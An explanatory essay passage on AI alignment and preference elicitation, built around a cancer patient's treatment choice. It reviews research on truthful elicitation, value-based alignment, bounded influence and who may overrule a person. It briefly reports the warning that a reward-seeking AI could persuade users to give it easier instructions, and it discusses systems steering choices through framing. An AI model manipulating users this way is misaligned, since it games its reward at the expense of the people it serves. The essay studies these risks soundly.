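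The errors people make when they are uninformed don't necessarily cancel out. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to an app that is worth $3 to half the population and nothing to the other half. Everyone gets the same free trial, which is equally likely to be flattering or accurate. A flattering trial pleases everyone, while an accurate one pleases only the half who would benefit from the app. Nobody knows which kind of trial it was, and finding out for certain what the app is worth to you takes more than $3 worth of effort.

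Under the BDM procedure, nobody makes that effort. People who disliked the trial know the app is worthless to them and say $0. People who liked it have a two-in-three chance of benefiting from the app, so they truthfully say $2.

| Kind of trial | Who likes it | Average truthful answer | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Everyone | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Accurate | Half of them | $1.00 | $1.50 |

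The answers are honest, and a larger sample doesn't help. Someone who knew only that half of people benefit could have given the right average without asking anyone.

Camara and colleagues add a bet in which each participant, before stating her own price, predicts the average price the others will state. The more accurate her prediction, the more she earns. In the app example, that average depends on whether the trial was flattering or accurate. Someone who liked the trial but then finds the app useless to her can infer that the trial was flattering, so investigating her own value improves her prediction. If 80% of the people who liked the trial investigate, the average price is $1.60 after a flattering trial and $1.40 after an accurate one. The closer these averages get, the less a participant gains from investigating, so the designer has to raise the reward to close the remaining gap.

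The paper proves that, in a favourable equilibrium, the average answer of a very large group approaches the true average. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The result can hold even if some people don't learn their exact values, as long as the remaining errors cancel out across the group.

There are also equilibria in which nobody investigates, because uninformed people's answers may contain nothing worth predicting. Even then, the estimate is no worse than the best one the designer could have made from participants' initial expectations. Camara and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee even this for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. Their procedure also needs rewards that grow without limit as the group grows. They have not tested it on people, and it pays for predictions using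 a scoring rule closely related to the one that led many participants to misreport in experiments by Danz and colleagues.

The procedure wouldn't tell the hospital what Nora would choose, because it estimates only an average. It could matter more to developers who collect feedback on AI systems. An annotator who glances at some code and prefers the tidier version may be honest, but she hasn't run it. Betting on her colleagues' verdicts would give her a reason to run it only if that helped her predict what they would say. If they all judge by appearance, she would have a better chance of winning the bet by studying how the code looks.

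### Reasons instead of rankings

Even a fully informed choice wouldn't show why Nora made it, because a preference only ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is one reason not to make preferences the target of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. If Nora chooses surgery, she may want the best chance of seeing her son grow up, or she may fear radiation because of her father's illness. A system that learns only her choice can't predict what she would want if a new drug became available.

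Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each value that matters to her, weighs those judgments against one another where she can, and then decides. For Nora, the chance of a longer life favours surgery, and getting safely through the next month favours radiation. She may be unable to weigh one against the other, but a model that gives each option a single score assumes that she always can. If she can't, a description that draws attention to deaths may determine her choice because nothing else settles it.

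Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. Annotation already partly resembles this, since someone who judges how well a reply follows instructions is applying a criterion, not necessarily reporting what she wants for herself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that training fixes people's judgments as they were when collected, although users and the world keep changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think it reasonable to learn a single score for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality.

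A standard for medical advisers might require the system to give Nora both descriptions, check that she understands them, point out that her answers conflict and accept her decision. The system could follow this standard without knowing what she "really" prefers, which is a considerable advantage. But developers would still have to learn what the standard requires by asking people, and those answers would also depend on the wording, on how people understood the criterion and on how carefully they looked. Changing the target therefore doesn't remove the problems of elicitation, and it may add some, because people have to agree on what counts as good advice to a cancer patient.

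### When the system helps to form the preference

An AI system that talks to Nora for several weeks will probably influence what she wants. Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should include measuring and governing this influence, because no one can eliminate it. In their view, preferences change through interaction and have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. They propose that a system try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints.

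| Constraint | What it would mean for Nora's adviser |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper commitments |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid outcomes that she would later reject |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far her preferences move from where they would otherwise have gone |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open while it is unclear what she wants |

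The case of the two doctors shows how hard epistemic integrity and reflective endorsement are to apply. Both descriptions of surgery are accurate, so the system could give Nora only the one that leads her to choose surgery without violating epistemic integrity. Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences she has at the end, which the system may have helped to form. Her case also involves a selection effect, since patients who die in the operation can't say later that they regret it.

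Bounded influence addresses the problem more directly. At each point, the designer compares Nora's expected preferences with those expected under a *baseline*, such as reading a leaflet, and limits both the gap and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose she would stay at 50 on a 100-point scale of willingness to have surgery if she read the leaflet, but ends at 60 after ten conversations with the system. If the system moves her 10 points in the first conversation and keeps her there, the gaps add up to 100. If it moves her one point in each conversation, they add up to 55. The measure therefore penalizes early influence more heavily than gradual influence.

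The result also depends on the baseline. If the leaflet describes survivors, a system that describes deaths appears to push her away from surgery. If the two descriptions are swapped, the system appears to push her towards it. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when addiction or discrimination has shaped what they want. They present their mathematics as a sketch and leave the measures and limits open.

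A stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, but often few other options do. Nora favours surgery under one set of preferences and radiation under another, so the system could recommend neither.

Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that software already influences people on a large scale. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. These results make the concern credible, but the experiments measured emotions, political attitudes and well-being, not how much an AI adviser would change the treatment a patient wants.

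### Who may overrule Nora?

The best argument for keeping preferences as the target is that the alternatives let the designer overrule the person. Suppose Nora refuses surgery, and the system's task is to serve her considered values. Its designer can always say that a wiser Nora would have agreed to it. Her protests won't refute this, because the designer has already decided to discount that kind of evidence. A system that follows her choices may also misjudge her, but she can correct it by choosing differently.

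Infante and colleagues support a version of this defence. Economists often address their advice to an imaginary benevolent planner, but we can also think of public officials as agents employed by citizens. A citizen who knows that her choices sometimes depend on context may still want officials to respect those choices. Sugden has proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, which requires no theory of the preferences behind their choices. Similarly, Nora might know that the wording affects her decision and still prefer to make it herself rather than leave it to a hospital's model of her.

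This defence works better for decisions about her own life than for decisions that affect others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some preferences are morally unacceptable, and respecting people's choices gives a system no reason to help someone hurt a neighbour.

Even in Nora's own case, someone has to choose the words. Thaler and Sunstein make the same point about the cafeteria, where the director has to put the cake somewhere. A system that follows Nora's choice can still steer it by deciding which figures she sees, and it may have an incentive to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that seeks reward across many situations could gain by persuading users to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. Respecting people's choices therefore protects them only if something also limits how the system may influence those choices.

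For Nora, the hospital should start with the corrections that override her least. It can explain what the form does and ask again, offer to tell her what recovery is like, and show her the numbers of survivors and deaths side by side. If she then decides, the system should follow her decision. If she is still torn, it should record that she is undecided instead of choosing one of her answers and calling it her preference. She may be unconscious when her doctors have to act, so it should also ask her now whom she would trust to decide.
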